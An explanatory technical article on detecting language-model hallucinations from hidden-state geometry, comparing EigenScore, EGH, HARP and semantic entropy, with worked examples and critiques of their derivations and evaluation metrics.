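# Detecting hallucinations from the geometry of a language model's hidden states

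## Hidden states, sampled answers and how detectors are scored

Large language models, the programs behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, sometimes write fluent but false text, which researchers call hallucination. A hallucination detector gives each answer a score that is higher when an error is more likely, so that a developer can withhold the answer, warn the user or send the question to a search engine instead. Many detectors use only the finished text, while others use the numbers the model computes while writing it. Geometric detectors, one family of the second kind, represent an answer as a point or a cloud of points in a space of several thousand dimensions, and base the score on where the points lie or how far they spread.

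Three methods show the range of what detectors measure. EigenScore, introduced in *INSIDE* (Chen, Liu and colleagues, 2024), measures how far apart the model's states for several answers to one question are. *HARP* (Hu, Tu and colleagues, 2025) uses the part of an answer's vectors that barely affects the choice of the next word. EGH, from a separate group led by Xiaomeng Hu (2024), uses the difference between the model's state for an answer when it follows the question and its state for the same answer alone.

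### What counts as a hallucination

Hallucination covers at least two kinds of failure. The survey *Large Language Models Hallucination* (Alansari and Luqman, 2025) separates factuality from faithfulness. An answer fails on factuality if it conflicts with known facts, as when a model gives Jeddah as the capital of Saudi Arabia, or if nobody could verify it. It fails on faithfulness if it departs from the user's instructions or the text they supplied. An answer can fail on one without failing on the other. In one of the survey's examples, a user asks who wrote *Pride and Prejudice*, and the model names the right author but adds that she completed the manuscript in 1797. That detail may well be true, but it is missing from the source, so the answer is unfaithful. Conversely, a model that copies a mistake from a supplied passage is faithful to the passage but factually wrong.

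Studies of geometric detectors mostly sidestep this distinction with a mechanical test. Each question in a dataset comes with a reference answer, and an answer that does not match it closely enough counts as a hallucination. ROUGE-L measures word overlap by the longest sequence of words that two texts share in the same order, gaps allowed. For HARP, Hu and colleagues count an answer as correct if its ROUGE-L score against the reference exceeds 0.7, or if its score from BLEURT, a model trained to rate similarity of meaning, exceeds 0.5. Chen and colleagues use a ROUGE-L threshold of 0.5 and report separate results for a second test, which requires a similarity above 0.9 between vectors that another model computes for the answer and the reference. The same answer can therefore count as correct in one paper and as a hallucination in the other.

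Word-overlap scores also fall when a correct answer is longer than the reference. Suppose the reference is "Paris" and the model writes "The capital of France is Paris". The answer contains the whole reference, but only one of its six words matches, so the combined ROUGE-L score is about 0.29. If the label depends only on whether this score reaches 0.5, the correct answer is labelled a hallucination. Newer work tends to use a language model to label answers instead. The benchmark *OpenHalDet* (Li, Fang and colleagues, 2026) uses GPT-4o-mini to compare each answer with the references and mark it as correct, hallucinated or an abstention, then drops the abstentions before scoring any detector.

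Some of the datasets do supply a passage. HARP's tests on TyDiQA, a reading-comprehension set, include the passage in the prompt but still label answers by comparing them with the reference answer, so they measure match with the reference rather than support from the passage. Support is the more natural standard for summaries, where no single wording is right. In *Entropy Distribution as a Fingerprint for Hallucinations in Generative Models*, Villani, Deshpande and colleagues (2026) explicitly leave the definition of hallucination to an "oracle", which could be a human expert or a model acting as judge, and build a detector that tries to reproduce its verdicts efficiently. The score of any detector that learns from labels likewise depends on what those labels mean.

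### Tokens, layers and hidden states

A language model first splits text into tokens, which are word pieces often three or four characters long. It turns each token into a vector, or list of numbers, and passes the vectors through a stack of layers. Each layer updates every token's vector using the tokens before it. A hidden state is the vector for one token at one layer, which many papers call an "embedding". Its length depends on the model. It has 3,584 numbers in Qwen-2.5-7B-Instruct and 4,096 in LLaMA-3.1-8B, the two models on which Hu and colleagues tested HARP.

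After the last layer comes the unembedding matrix, which turns the final hidden state *h* into one score for every token in the vocabulary:

$$\text{scores} = W_{\text{unemb}} \cdot h$$

The software converts these scores into probabilities and draws the next token at random according to them. A setting called temperature controls how random the draw is. When it is near zero, the software almost always picks the most likely token. This step reduces thousands of numbers to a single word piece, and the information lost is the main reason to look at hidden states. Chen and colleagues argue that the states retain dense information about meaning that is lost in the decoded text.

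A forward pass is one run of the input through all the model's layers. Generating an answer takes about one pass per token, but processing an existing answer takes only one, because the model can handle all its tokens together. The literature uses the term loosely. For example, Villani and colleagues contrast their "single forward pass" with methods that need five or more, but they are counting generated answers.

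An answer of twenty tokens has twenty hidden states at every layer, so a detector that wants one vector per answer has to choose or combine. One option is to average the states of the answer's *T* tokens:

$$z = \frac{1}{T}\sum_{t=1}^{T} h_t$$

The other is to keep only the last token's state, on the reasoning that the model has by then processed the whole answer. Chen and colleagues take the last token at a middle layer and report that it beats averaging. However, the average they plot comes from the final layer, where they found that states do markedly worse than at middle layers, so the comparison changes both the layer and the choice of tokens. Li and colleagues average over the answer's tokens by default, which may contribute to differences between their results for a method and those its inventors reported. HARP instead scores every token separately and gives the answer the highest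 of those scores. In the paper's example, a model names Shanghai as the capital of the United States. The token "Shanghai" scores 0.73, while every token of the correct answer scores below 0.01.

### Detectors that compare sampled answers

The usual alternatives to geometric methods are sampling-based detectors, which have the model answer the same question several times, with some randomness, and score how much the answers disagree. *SelfCheckGPT* (Manakul, Liusie and Gales, 2023) states the premise that sampled answers should contain the same facts when the model has learned about the subject in training, but should diverge and contradict each other when it is making facts up.

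Lexical similarity, the simplest version, is the average ROUGE-L over all *K*(*K* − 1)/2 pairs of *K* sampled answers. A low average suggests a hallucination. However, two answers with the same meaning but different wording look like disagreement.

SelfCheckGPT works sentence by sentence, which suits longer texts. Manakul and colleagues generated a main response at temperature 0 and then twenty more at temperature 1, and compared each sentence of the main response with all twenty. They tried five ways of comparing:

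- BERTScore, which finds the most similar sentence in each sample and measures how close it is;
- multiple-choice questions written from the main response, which a second system answers using each sample in turn;
- a simple word-frequency model built from the samples, under which an unusual sentence gets a low probability;
- a classifier trained to recognise when one text contradicts another;
- a prompt that asks a language model whether the sample supports the sentence.

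In the last variant, "yes" counts as 0 and "no" as 1, and the score is the mean over the samples, so a sentence that fifteen of the twenty samples fail to support scores 0.75. The labels came from annotators rather than from comparison with reference answers. The annotators checked 1,908 sentences from 238 Wikipedia-style passages written by GPT-3 and found 73% of the sentences at least partly inaccurate.

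Semantic entropy deals with the paraphrase problem directly. Kuhn, Gal and Farquhar (2023), in *Semantic Uncertainty*, group the sampled answers by meaning before measuring their spread. Two answers go into the same group if each entails the other, given the question, and a smaller language model trained on entailment makes that judgement. Against 300 hand-labelled cases it was right about 93% of the time on TriviaQA, a trivia dataset, and 95.5% on CoQA, a set of conversational questions. The spread is then the entropy over the groups, where *p* is the probability of each meaning *c*:

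$$SE = -\sum_{c} p_c \ln p_c$$

In an example from Kuhn and colleagues, a model asked for the capital of France answers "Paris" with probability 0.5, "It's Paris" with probability 0.4 and "London" with probability 0.1. The entropy is 0.94 if these count as three different answers, and 0.33 if the first two count as the same answer.

Farquhar, Kossen and colleagues (2024), in *Detecting hallucinations in large language models using semantic entropy*, developed the method further and added a version that needs no probabilities, only counts. Take ten sampled answers to "What is the capital of Australia?", seven of which say Canberra in one form or another and three Sydney. The two meanings have shares of 0.7 and 0.3, and

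$$SE = -(0.7 \ln 0.7 + 0.3 \ln 0.3) \approx 0.25 + 0.36 = 0.61$$

Ten answers with one meaning would give an entropy of 0, and ten with different meanings would give ln 10, about 2.30. Lexical similarity would be 0.53 if the seven answers were identical to each other, the three were identical to each other, and the two wordings had no words in common, because 24 of the 45 pairs would match perfectly. Any rewording among the seven would lower the lexical similarity without changing the entropy.

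The entropy of 0.61 describes the question as a whole, so it is the same for the seven Canberra answers and the three Sydney answers. It can be used to flag the question as risky, but not to tell which answer to distrust.

The grouping step can also cause false alarms. Farquhar and colleagues report a case in which a model was asked when the broadcaster BSkyB launched its digital service. The model sometimes gave the full date and sometimes just the year. The algorithm put these answers into different groups, so the entropy was high even though the answers hardly disagreed.

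### Errors that the model repeats

If the model says Sydney all ten times, the entropy is 0 and the lexical similarity is at its maximum, just as they would be if it gave the correct answer all ten times. Drawing more samples does not separate the two cases. Farquhar and colleagues acknowledge this limit and aim to detect only what they call confabulations, wrong answers that are also arbitrary, meaning that they change with the random seed. For example, a model asked for the target of the cancer drug sotorasib may name the right mutation on one run and a neighbouring one on the next. Their method does not help with misconceptions the model absorbed from its training data, which it may repeat on every run.

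This matters more as models grow, because repeated errors make up a larger share of their mistakes. *Too Consistent to Detect* (2025) compares models of increasing size and finds that inconsistent errors become much rarer, while self-consistent errors, the same wrong response in sample after sample, stay about as frequent or increase. All four types of detection method in the study had serious trouble with self-consistent errors. Adding hidden states from a second model improved the results, since different models often repeat different mistakes.

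### AUROC, trained detectors and label-free detectors

Detectors produce scores on different scales, and nearly all the studies compare them by AUROC, the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve. AUROC is the probability that a randomly chosen hallucinated answer gets a higher score than a randomly chosen correct one. Suppose two hallucinated answers score 0.9 and 0.4, and three correct ones score 0.6, 0.3 and 0.1. There are six ways to pair a hallucinated answer with a correct one, and the hallucinated answer scores higher in every pair except 0.4 and 0.6. Five of the six pairs are in the right order, so the AUROC is about 83%. Guessing gives 50% and perfect separation gives 100%. A result well under 50% means that the detector tends to give correct answers higher scores than hallucinated ones on that dataset.

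AUROC uses only the order of the scores, so a high value does not provide a threshold above which to reject an answer. The value also depends on which answers are paired. A pair can usually combine an answer to an easy question with an answer to a hard one, so a detector can do well by recognising hard questions. Within-question AUROC uses only pairs of answers to the same question. Semantic entropy gives both answers in such a pair the same score, so its within-question AUROC is always 50% when ties count as half.

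AUROC also depends on how answers are labelled as correct or incorrect. When Chen and colleagues raised the ROUGE-L threshold for a correct answer from 0.3 to 0.7, the AUROC of EigenScore on one dataset rose from 76.4% to 83.5% with the detector unchanged. Answer length can also distort AUROC. *Self-Attention as Transport* (Dahlem, Maniloff and Misiura, 2026) cites earlier findings that detector scores and correctness labels can share a length bias, and that rules based on length alone can match complex detectors under the standard automatic labels. Controlling for length lowered the AUROC of the paper's own attention-based measures by up to 28 percentage points.

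Detectors also differ in where their formulas come from. A trained detector gets its formula from training on answers already labelled correct or hallucinated. It is often a probe, a small classifier that takes the hidden states of a frozen model as input. HARP's probe has two layers and outputs a number between 0 and 1. A label-free detector, such as semantic entropy or EigenScore, uses a fixed formula. Farquhar and colleagues object to training because it assumes future questions will resemble past ones. The argument for training is that labels can reveal patterns nobody thought to write into a formula, perhaps including patterns in errors that the model repeats. Even with a label-free detector, a developer needs some labelled answers to set a sensible threshold.

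### Three senses of "across generations"

Descriptions of these detectors often refer to three different procedures as comparison across several generated answers. For each new question, EigenScore has the model generate *K* answers (ten in the main experiments of Chen and colleagues) and computes a score from how their vectors spread. HARP needs several answers only in training, where Hu and colleagues generate ten per question and label each one. After training, the detector scores a single answer from its hidden states. EGH uses one answer throughout and compares two readings of it, one with the question and one without.

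EigenScore can miss repeated errors because it measures disagreement between sampled answers. If all ten answers make the same mistake in similar words, their vectors lie close together and the score is low. The formulas of HARP and EGH contain no term for disagreement between answers, so they may catch such an error, but this is not guaranteed.

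## Comparing an answer's states with and without the question: the theory of EGH

In *Embedding and Gradient Say Wrong*, Xiaomeng Hu, Yiming Zhang and colleagues (2024) base EGH on the assumption that a model relies less on its input when it hallucinates and engages in more "free expression". If that is right, removing the question should change the model's predictions less for a hallucinated answer than for a correct one. For example, "Canberra" is an unlikely first word when the model has no question, because almost any word could open the text, but it becomes the most likely one after "What is the capital of Australia?" Under EGH's premise, such a large change in the predictions indicates a correct answer.

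An earlier paper, Filippova's *Controlled Hallucinations* (2020), used this comparison to grade training data for a system that turns tables of facts into short biographies. By an earlier count, 62% of the biographies in the dataset contained information missing from their tables, and a model trained on such examples learns to add unsupported details. Filippova trained two models of the same design on the same biographies. One received the table and the text so far, and the other received only the text. If the table gives a birth date, the model with the table puts most of its probability on the right month, while the other spreads its probability about evenly over all twelve.

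A detail that the table lacks has the opposite effect. Suppose a biography says that someone "is a french writer" and the table lists the profession but not the nationality. After "is a", the model with the table expects "writer", so it gives "french" a lower probability than the other model does. Filippova's score is the share of tokens for which the model with the table guessed wrong and the model without it gave the actual token a higher probability:

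$$hal(x,y) = \frac{1}{|y|}\sum_{t=1}^{|y|} \left[\, \tilde{y}_t \neq y_t \ \text{ and } \ p(y_t \mid y_{<t}) > p(y_t \mid x, y_{<t}) \,\right]$$

Here *x* is the table, *y* is the biography, *ỹ*<sub>t</sub> is the guess of the model with the table, and the bracket equals 1 when both conditions hold and 0 otherwise. Filippova sorted the training examples into five bands by this score, put a tag for the band in front of each table, and asked the trained model for output from the cleanest band. Human raters judged 66% of its sentences faithful, compared with 51% for the same design without tags, and its sentences covered just as many facts from the table. EGH applies the comparison to finished answers, uses one model in both roles, and takes its features from the hidden states.

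### The two passes

EGH runs the model over the answer twice. The first input is the question followed by the answer. The second replaces the question with zeros, which a mask excludes from the computation, so the answer's tokens have the same positions in both inputs. Neither pass generates text. At each position, the model receives the answer's actual tokens so far, and the software records the hidden state and the next-token probabilities.

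Call the probabilities at position *t* *p*<sub>t</sub> with the question and *q*<sub>t</sub> without it. EGH measures the gap between them by Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, a standard measure of how far one probability distribution is from another. For every token *v* in the vocabulary it takes the logarithm of the ratio of the two probabilities, then averages these logarithms using the first distribution as weights. Summing over the answer's positions gives the total gap *D*:

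$$D = \sum_{t} \mathrm{KL}(q_t \,\|\, p_t), \qquad \mathrm{KL}(q \,\|\, p) = \sum_{v} q(v) \ln \frac{q(v)}{p(v)}$$

KL divergence is zero when the two distributions are identical and positive otherwise. For a two-token vocabulary with *q* = (0.5, 0.5) and *p* = (0.6, 0.4), it is 0.5 ln(0.5/0.6) + 0.5 ln(0.5/0.4), or about 0.020. Swapping *p* and *q* gives a slightly different number, but the difference is negligible when the distributions are close.

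The simplest detector would flag any answer with a small *D*. On samples from HaluEval, a benchmark of correct and hallucinated texts, Xiaomeng Hu and colleagues report a lower mean KL divergence for hallucinated texts (6.7 × 10<sup>−5</sup>) than for the others (9.6 × 10<sup>−5</sup>), as predicted. However, the standard deviation among the others is as large as their mean, so the two groups overlap heavily. Hu and colleagues call a threshold on *D* imprecise and argue that too much information is lost when the model converts its states into probabilities, so EGH uses the states themselves.

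### From the gap to two vectors

The bridge from *D* to the hidden states is a Taylor expansion, which approximates a function near a known point from its value and its slopes at that point. A gradient is the full list of slopes. For each number in the hidden state, it gives the rate at which *D* changes as that number changes. Let *h*<sub>0</sub> be the state for an answer token without the question and *h*<sub>Q</sub> the state with it. If *D* is treated as a function of the state, and the expansion starts at *h*<sub>0</sub>, the first-order approximation is

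$$D(h_Q) \approx D(h_0) + \nabla D(h_0) \cdot (h_Q - h_0)$$

EGH uses the two vectors on the right-hand side, the gradient and the difference between the states, as its features. The algorithm runs as follows.

1. Run both passes and keep the states and probabilities at the answer's tokens.
2. Compute *D* from the probabilities.
3. Subtract one set of states from the other to get the embedding difference *E*.
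4. Work backwards through the model's computation from *D* to the states to get the gradient *G*, which has as many numbers as *E*.
5. Mix the two as λ*E* + (1 − λ)*G*, with λ = 0.8, the best of five values in a trial on one dialogue task.
6. Average over the answer's tokens, so that answers of any length give one vector of fixed size.
7. Pass that vector to a three-layer neural network, which classifies the answer as hallucinated or not.

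The last step makes EGH a trained detector. The network learns from the labels which directions and sizes are associated with hallucination. The algorithm does not require a large *E* to mean "correct", so the network could in principle learn a rule that has little to do with the premise.

### Where the expansion breaks down

The expansion does not give the approximation it seems to give. The calculation that follows checks this and does not come from the EGH paper.

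At the starting point, *h*<sub>Q</sub> equals *h*<sub>0</sub>, so the two distributions are the same and *D* is zero. Since *D* is never negative, this is its minimum, where the gradient of a smooth function is zero. Both terms on the right-hand side are therefore zero, and the first-order expansion gives *D* ≈ 0 regardless of what the question contributed.

The two-token vocabulary illustrates this numerically. Moving from (0.5, 0.5) to (0.6, 0.4) gives a KL divergence of about 0.020, while moving only to (0.51, 0.49) gives about 0.0002. Making the step ten times smaller makes the divergence about a hundred times smaller, so the divergence grows with the square of the step. If there were a linear term, the divergence would have been only about ten times smaller.

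This is a textbook property of KL divergence. *New insights and perspectives on the natural gradient method* (2014), a paper on training neural networks, gives the Taylor series for two nearby distributions as ½*d*<sup>T</sup>*Fd* plus terms of third order and higher, where *d* is the step and *F* is the Fisher information matrix. *FAdam* (2024), a paper on a popular training algorithm, works through the terms individually and finds that the constant and linear terms are zero. Both papers vary the model's weights rather than its hidden states, but the same argument applies because KL divergence is lowest when the two distributions are identical.

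For the state that enters the unembedding matrix, the first non-zero term has a simple form. Changing that state by *E* changes the score of each token *v* by some amount *s*<sub>v</sub>, and

$$D \approx \tfrac{1}{2}\,\mathrm{Var}(s)$$

where the variance weights each token by its probability at the starting point. In the two-token example, raising the first token's score by ln(0.6/0.4) ≈ 0.405 produces the move to (0.6, 0.4). Half the variance is then 0.0206, close to the exact 0.0204. This formula uses *E* twice and does not use a first-order gradient at all.

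So what is *G*? It cannot be the gradient in the expansion, because that would be a list of zeros, and the paper reports that a classifier can work with *G* alone. The algorithm appears to differentiate *D* at the end of the two real passes, when the states have already moved apart. If it does so with respect to the state behind *p*, just before the unembedding matrix, the result is

$$G = W_{\text{unemb}}^{\top}(p - q)$$

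This is the change in the predicted probabilities, mapped back into the space of hidden states. It is sensible to measure, and it could also have repaired the derivation. When a function grows with the square of the step, its slope at the end of the step, multiplied by the step, is twice its value, so half the product of *G* and *E* is close to *D*. In the two-token example, the probabilities change by 0.1 and −0.1 and the scores by 0.405 and 0, so half the product is 0.0203.

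EGH, however, adds the two vectors instead of multiplying them, and their weighted sum does not determine their product. For example, if the vectors were single numbers, *E* = 1 and *G* = 0 would give a weighted sum of 0.8 and a product of 0, while *E* = 0.5 and *G* = 2 would give the same sum but a product of 1. The classifier would receive the same input in both cases.

The paper's results also suggest that EGH does not succeed by approximating *D*. Xiaomeng Hu and colleagues gave a simple classifier *D*, the KL divergence, together with the closely related cross-entropy. It classified 67.7% of HaluEval's question-answering items correctly, compared with 97.2% for EGH. Even a perfect approximation of *D* could hardly have done better than *D*. The Taylor expansion is a reason to look at *E* and *G*, but it does not show that they measure reliance on the question, so the case for using them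 has to come from experiments. Alansari and Luqman nevertheless repeat the Taylor account in their survey to describe how EGH works.

Gradients may still be useful without this derivation. *Grad Detect* (2026) computes gradients layer by layer and compares each with reference gradients by cosine similarity, which measures how closely two vectors point in the same direction. The method needs one forward and one backward pass, and doesn't require running the answer without the question. *Grad Detect* reports that, across eleven models, the final five layers held over 97% of the gradient signal that separated the classes. This gives some support for using *G* as a feature, but not for adding it to *E*.

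### Errors that ignore the question and errors that fit it

Even if EGH's derivation were sound, its premise would cover only some errors, those in which the answer disregards the question. Xiaomeng Hu and colleagues describe "heuristic errors", in which a model answers from past patterns without taking in the question, and class them as input-conflicting hallucinations. They argue that these errors are common in question answering because many questions resemble each other, and they attribute EGH's strong results there to this. In dialogue, where contexts are longer and questions less alike, they expect fewer such errors and find EGH less effective.

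A false answer that fits the question is harder to detect. "Sydney" depends on "What is the capital of Australia?" about as much as "Canberra" does. Both are improbable openings for a text without the question and much more probable with it. According to the paper's appendix, models are most likely to produce fact-conflicting hallucinations on short, general questions, and EGH is not very good at detecting these because it uses no outside source of knowledge. The paper gives this as one of two reasons why EGH fell below the baseline on HaluEval's general questions. The other is that only 815 of the 5,000 examples were hallucinations.

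This limits how well EGH can be expected to catch the repeated mistakes that sampling-based detectors miss. Many of these mistakes are probably like the Sydney one, where the question itself prompts the wrong answer, and the premise gives no reason to expect a low *D* in such cases.

Cheang, Chan and colleagues (2025), in *Do LLMs Really Know What They Don't Know?*, ran an experiment that comes close to testing EGH's premise. They had LLaMA-3-8B complete 12,293 sentence openings such as "Barack Obama was born in the city of". They then blocked the flow of information from the words that name the subject, here "Barack Obama", and measured how much the model's predictions changed. For 7,381 of the 8,787 hallucinations, the change was no greater than the average for correct completions, which is broadly what the premise predicts. The other 1,406, or 16%, depended on the subject more than the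 average correct completion did. The paper's example is "Chicago" as Obama's birthplace. His name and the city often occur together in training text, and the association that helps the model say where he studied also leads it to give the wrong birthplace.

The 84% below the cut-off is not a detection rate, because the cut-off is an average and some correct completions also lie below it. The experiment also removed only the subject, whereas EGH removes the whole question. Still, when Cheang and colleagues trained probes on LLaMA's internal data, the probes separated correct answers from hallucinations below the cut-off with an AUROC of 91–93%, but from those above it with an AUROC of only 58–69%. The study did not test EGH, so its figures might differ.

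Errors that depend on the subject were also concentrated among well-known subjects. For subjects whose Wikipedia pages had the most views, 14% of completions were errors of this kind and 34% were errors below the cut-off, so nearly three in ten errors depended on the subject. For subjects with the fewest views, the figures were 1% and 94%. If the same holds for whole questions, EGH's premise is least reliable on the topics people probably ask about most.

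Some wrong answers should even produce a large *D*, which is supposed to indicate a sound answer. Suppose the question is "Who wrote *Hamlet*?" and the answer under test is "Charles Dickens". The model gives "William" or "Shakespeare" a high probability as the first word when it has the question, but no word is especially likely when it doesn't. *D* is therefore large, because it compares the whole distributions and ignores which token came next. Filippova's score would probably count "Charles" as unsupported, because it measures whether the input made the actual token more or less likely. EGH's classifier might learn to recognise such a mismatch, because the vectors *E* and *G* retain the direction of the change as well as its size, and *E* includes states from after the model has processed "Charles". It would have to learn this from labelled examples, because the premise implies that the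 answer is sound.

### A reader's states in place of the writer's

The Dickens case would be rare if a model checked only its own answers at low temperature, since it would then have written the words to which it gave the highest probability. In EGH's main tests, however, the hidden states came from a model that had not written the text. ChatGPT wrote the hallucinated texts in HaluEval, and GPT-3 wrote the passages that Manakul and colleagues collected for SelfCheckGPT. OpenAI does not release the hidden states of either model, so Xiaomeng Hu and colleagues ran the texts through LLaMA-2-7B or OPT-6.7B, which have public weights.

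This changes what the method measures. The premise concerns how a model uses the question while it writes, but a second model's states can only show how much the question changes that second model's predictions for text it did not write. For example, if ChatGPT correctly recalls an obscure fact that LLaMA-2-7B never learned, the question may do little to help LLaMA predict the answer, and the gap will be small even though ChatGPT made full use of the question. The results on these texts are therefore evidence that a second model's states can be used to sort them into correct and hallucinated, which is useful in practice, but they do not test whether a model neglects the question when it hallucinates.

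*LUMINA* (Yeh, Li and Mallick, 2025), a later method, offers some evidence on how much the choice of reader matters. It detects hallucinations in retrieval-augmented generation, in which a system finds relevant documents and adds them to the prompt. It compares the model's predictions for an answer given the retrieved documents with its predictions given random ones. A small change suggests that the model made little use of the documents. Unlike *D*, this measure of change accounts for meaning, because a shift in probability between two tokens with similar vectors counts for less than a shift between unrelated ones. LUMINA also estimates how much the model drew on its own knowledge, from how late in the layers the final prediction emerges. The hallucination score is half this estimate minus half the measure of change, averaged over the answer's tokens. Computing it requires no labelled answers.

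Yeh and colleagues also checked whether their measure of document use captures what it is meant to, a check that EGH's derivation lacks. If the measure works, it should be higher for answers that a model wrote with documents than without them, and higher for summaries than for question answering. Both predictions held for all four models they tried. But LUMINA's premise holds only if the retrieved documents are correct and sufficient, so a model that copies an error from a document would get a good score.

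Yeh and colleagues mostly had the same model write and check the answers, but they also had six models check texts by seven writers, including GPT-3.5 and GPT-4. The checker did not always need to be the writer. On answers written by Llama3-8B, the older Llama2-7B did at least as well as Llama3-8B itself. In this setting the evidence is in the documents, which any checker can use. When a model must answer from memory, a checker that lacks the writer's knowledge is at a greater disadvantage, and the LUMINA results do not cover that case.

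## Measuring the spread of several sampled answers: the theory of EigenScore and its successors

Unlike EGH, EigenScore requires no labels and compares several sampled answers. Like semantic entropy, it measures disagreement among the answers, but it uses the geometry of their hidden states instead of grouping the answers by meaning.

### From ten answers to one number

Chen and colleagues compute the score in six steps.

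1. Have the model answer the question *K* = 10 times at a temperature of 0.5, drawing each token from the five most likely.
2. Keep the last token's hidden state at the middle layer for each answer, which gives ten vectors.
3. Subtract from each vector the average of its own numbers.
4. Fill a table of ten rows and ten columns with the similarities between answers. To get the similarity of two answers, multiply their vectors number by number and add up the products.
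5. Add a small constant, α = 0.001, to each entry on the table's diagonal.
6. Find the table's ten eigenvalues and average their logarithms.

Mathematicians call such a table a matrix. To see what its eigenvalues measure, picture each answer's vector as an arrow from the origin. One direction in the space captures more of the arrows' total squared length than any other, and the first eigenvalue is the amount it captures. The second eigenvalue is the most that any direction at right angles to the first can capture, and so on. If all the arrows coincide, one direction captures everything and the other eigenvalues are zero. Zero has no logarithm, which is why the method adds α. With Σ for the matrix of similarities, I for the matrix with ones on its diagonal and zeros elsewhere, and λ for the eigenvalues after step 5, the score is

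$$E = \frac{1}{K}\ln\det(\Sigma + \alpha I) = \frac{1}{K}\sum_{i=1}^{K} \ln \lambda_i$$

The determinant, written det, is the product of the eigenvalues.

A smaller example uses three answers instead of ten. Each answer's vector has length one, and its numbers already average zero. Two vectors have a similarity of 1 if they coincide and 0 if they are at right angles.

- If all three are identical, the eigenvalues are 3.001, 0.001 and 0.001. Their logarithms are 1.10, −6.91 and −6.91, and the score is −4.24.
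- If two are identical and the third is at right angles to them, the eigenvalues are 2.001, 1.001 and 0.001, and the score is −2.07.
- If all three are at right angles to each other, every eigenvalue is 1.001 and the score is about 0.

The score rises as the answers point in more directions. The scores Chen and colleagues report are consistent with base-10 logarithms, which would make these three values −1.84, −0.90 and 0. The base doesn't affect the ranking of questions.

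On the printed scale, LLaMA-7B scores −2.63 when it correctly answers "electors" ten times to a question about the princes who chose the Holy Roman Emperor. It also scores −2.63 when it names the Detroit Red Wings every time as the team with the most Stanley Cups, although the correct answer is the Montreal Canadiens. Like all sampling-based detectors, EigenScore misses errors that the model repeats in every sample.

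### Differences in wording

Chen and colleagues argue that using hidden states solves the paraphrase problem, because answers with the same meaning should have similar vectors. Their printed examples only partly support this. A hidden state depends on the exact tokens, so only word-for-word repeats give the same vector. In most of the examples, the number of eigenvalues above 0.001 equals the number of different strings among the answers. One batch, which contains both "robert f. kennedy" and "robert f kennedy", has six different strings and six eigenvalues above 0.001. The smallest, 0.005, adds about 0.07 to the score and presumably comes from the missing full stop.

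Small rewordings usually do little harm. A batch that mixes "a substitute" with "substitute" scores −2.40, far below the −1.74 at which Chen and colleagues start to flag answers in these examples. But several rewordings together can raise a batch's score above that threshold. When the model is asked when the Church stopped saying Mass in Latin, nine of its ten answers give 1969, worded as "1969", "in 1969", "around 1969" and two longer sentences, and the tenth gives 1965. The detector flags this batch because it scores −1.59. Chen and colleagues count this as a success because the reference answer is "from 1967 onwards", but the model's answers hardly disagreed. Semantic entropy would be only 0.33 if it put the nine answers in one group.

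### The claim that EigenScore is an entropy

Chen and colleagues justify the formula by saying it represents differential entropy, which is entropy for continuous quantities. If the answers' vectors follow a Gaussian distribution, the bell curve extended to many dimensions, their entropy is half the logarithm of the determinant of their covariance matrix, plus a constant. *Semantic Volume* (2025), which computes a similar determinant, makes the same link to entropy.

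The link requires a covariance matrix, but EigenScore's matrix isn't one in the required sense. This objection and its supporting calculations do not come from the published papers. The required covariance measures how the answers vary around the average answer, so computing it means subtracting the average of the ten vectors from each one. The published formula instead subtracts from each vector the mean of that vector's own numbers (4,096 of them in LLaMA-7B). This removes only the direction in which all the numbers are equal and leaves nearly everything the ten answers have in common. *HIDE and Seek* (2025) restates EigenScore with the same centring matrix and also calls the result a covariance.

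The printed eigenvalues suggest that the software follows the formula. Ten identical answers do not vary, so their true covariance matrix would be zero, and adding α would make every eigenvalue 0.001. But the first eigenvalue printed for the ten identical Red Wings answers is 5.24.

With the average answer removed, the three cases above would score −6.91, −4.51 and −2.30. The order is the same, so the score still detects disagreement despite the mistake. But the mistake makes the score closer to a volume than to an entropy. The determinant of a matrix of similarities is the squared volume of the slanted box whose edges are the vectors, all drawn from the origin. *Improving Semantic Uncertainty Quantification in LVLMs with Semantic Gaussian Processes* (2025) interprets a family of measures, including EigenScore, in this way.

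Correct centring would not fix two other problems. Ten answers can vary around their average in at most nine of the thousands of possible directions. A Gaussian with no spread in the remaining directions has an entropy of minus infinity, and only α makes it finite. The vectors for answers to a factual question are also unlikely to follow a Gaussian. If seven answers are Canberra and three are Sydney, their vectors probably form two clusters.

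### Vector length and the constant α

The score measures spread from the origin, so it depends on vector length even when the answers are identical. Doubling the length of every vector multiplies the eigenvalues by four, before α is added. In the three-answer example, this raises the score from −4.24 to −3.78 for identical answers and from 0 to 1.39 for answers at right angles. Some dependence on length would be legitimate, because differential entropy also changes with scale. But if the average answer were subtracted first, identical answers would score −6.91 at any length.

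In the printed examples, ten copies of "Edward Kenway" score −2.67, while ten copies of "electors" score −2.63. Neither batch contains any disagreement, so the gap must come from length. The gap is only 0.04 because length affects just one of the ten eigenvalues here. If two batches of ten very different answers differed in length by as much, all ten eigenvalues would change and the gap would be about 0.4. That is large, given that batches with clear disagreement score roughly between −1.7 and −1.0.

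α determines how large a difference between answers has to be before it counts. Directions with eigenvalues well below α add almost nothing, while those well above it add the logarithm of their ratio to α, divided by *K*. With α at 0.001, the missing full stop in "robert f kennedy" registers. With α at 0.1 it would barely matter. The right value also depends on the length of the vectors, because doubling every vector has the same effect on the ranking as dividing α by four. Hidden states differ in length between models and layers, so a value that suits the middle layer of LLaMA-7B need not suit another model. In OpenHalDet, Li and colleagues keep α at 0.001 but read the last available layer by default. A poor result for EigenScore under such settings could reflect the settings as well as the idea.

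*Semantic Volume* avoids the problem of length by scaling every vector to length one before it computes the determinant.

### Feature clipping

Chen and colleagues propose feature clipping to address errors that the model repeats. They observe that the next-to-last layer of LLaMA-7B produces many extreme values, and suggest that these make the model overconfident. Feature clipping limits those values while the model generates text. The software stores the states of 3,000 recent tokens and, for each position in the vector, finds the thresholds that cut off the highest and lowest 0.2% of values. It replaces any value beyond a threshold with the threshold itself. The idea comes from out-of-distribution detection, where researchers clip a classifier's internal values to reduce its confidence on unfamiliar inputs.

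Clipping is applied at the next-to-last layer, after the middle layer has been computed, so it cannot change the middle-layer state of a given piece of text. It can affect EigenScore only by changing which words the model writes. EigenScore then measures disagreement among answers from a slightly altered model, and clipping helps detection only if it increases disagreement more when the model is wrong than when it is right.

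Chen and colleagues offer little evidence of that. In two of their examples the model repeats the same error, and its answers average 15 and 13 extreme values. In the other two its errors vary, and the averages are 2 and 3. All four examples are labelled hallucinations, so we can't tell from them whether confident correct answers also come with many extreme values. A rule that clips the top and bottom 0.2% of values will clip about 16 of the 4,096 numbers in an average LLaMA-7B state, whether or not the model is overconfident.

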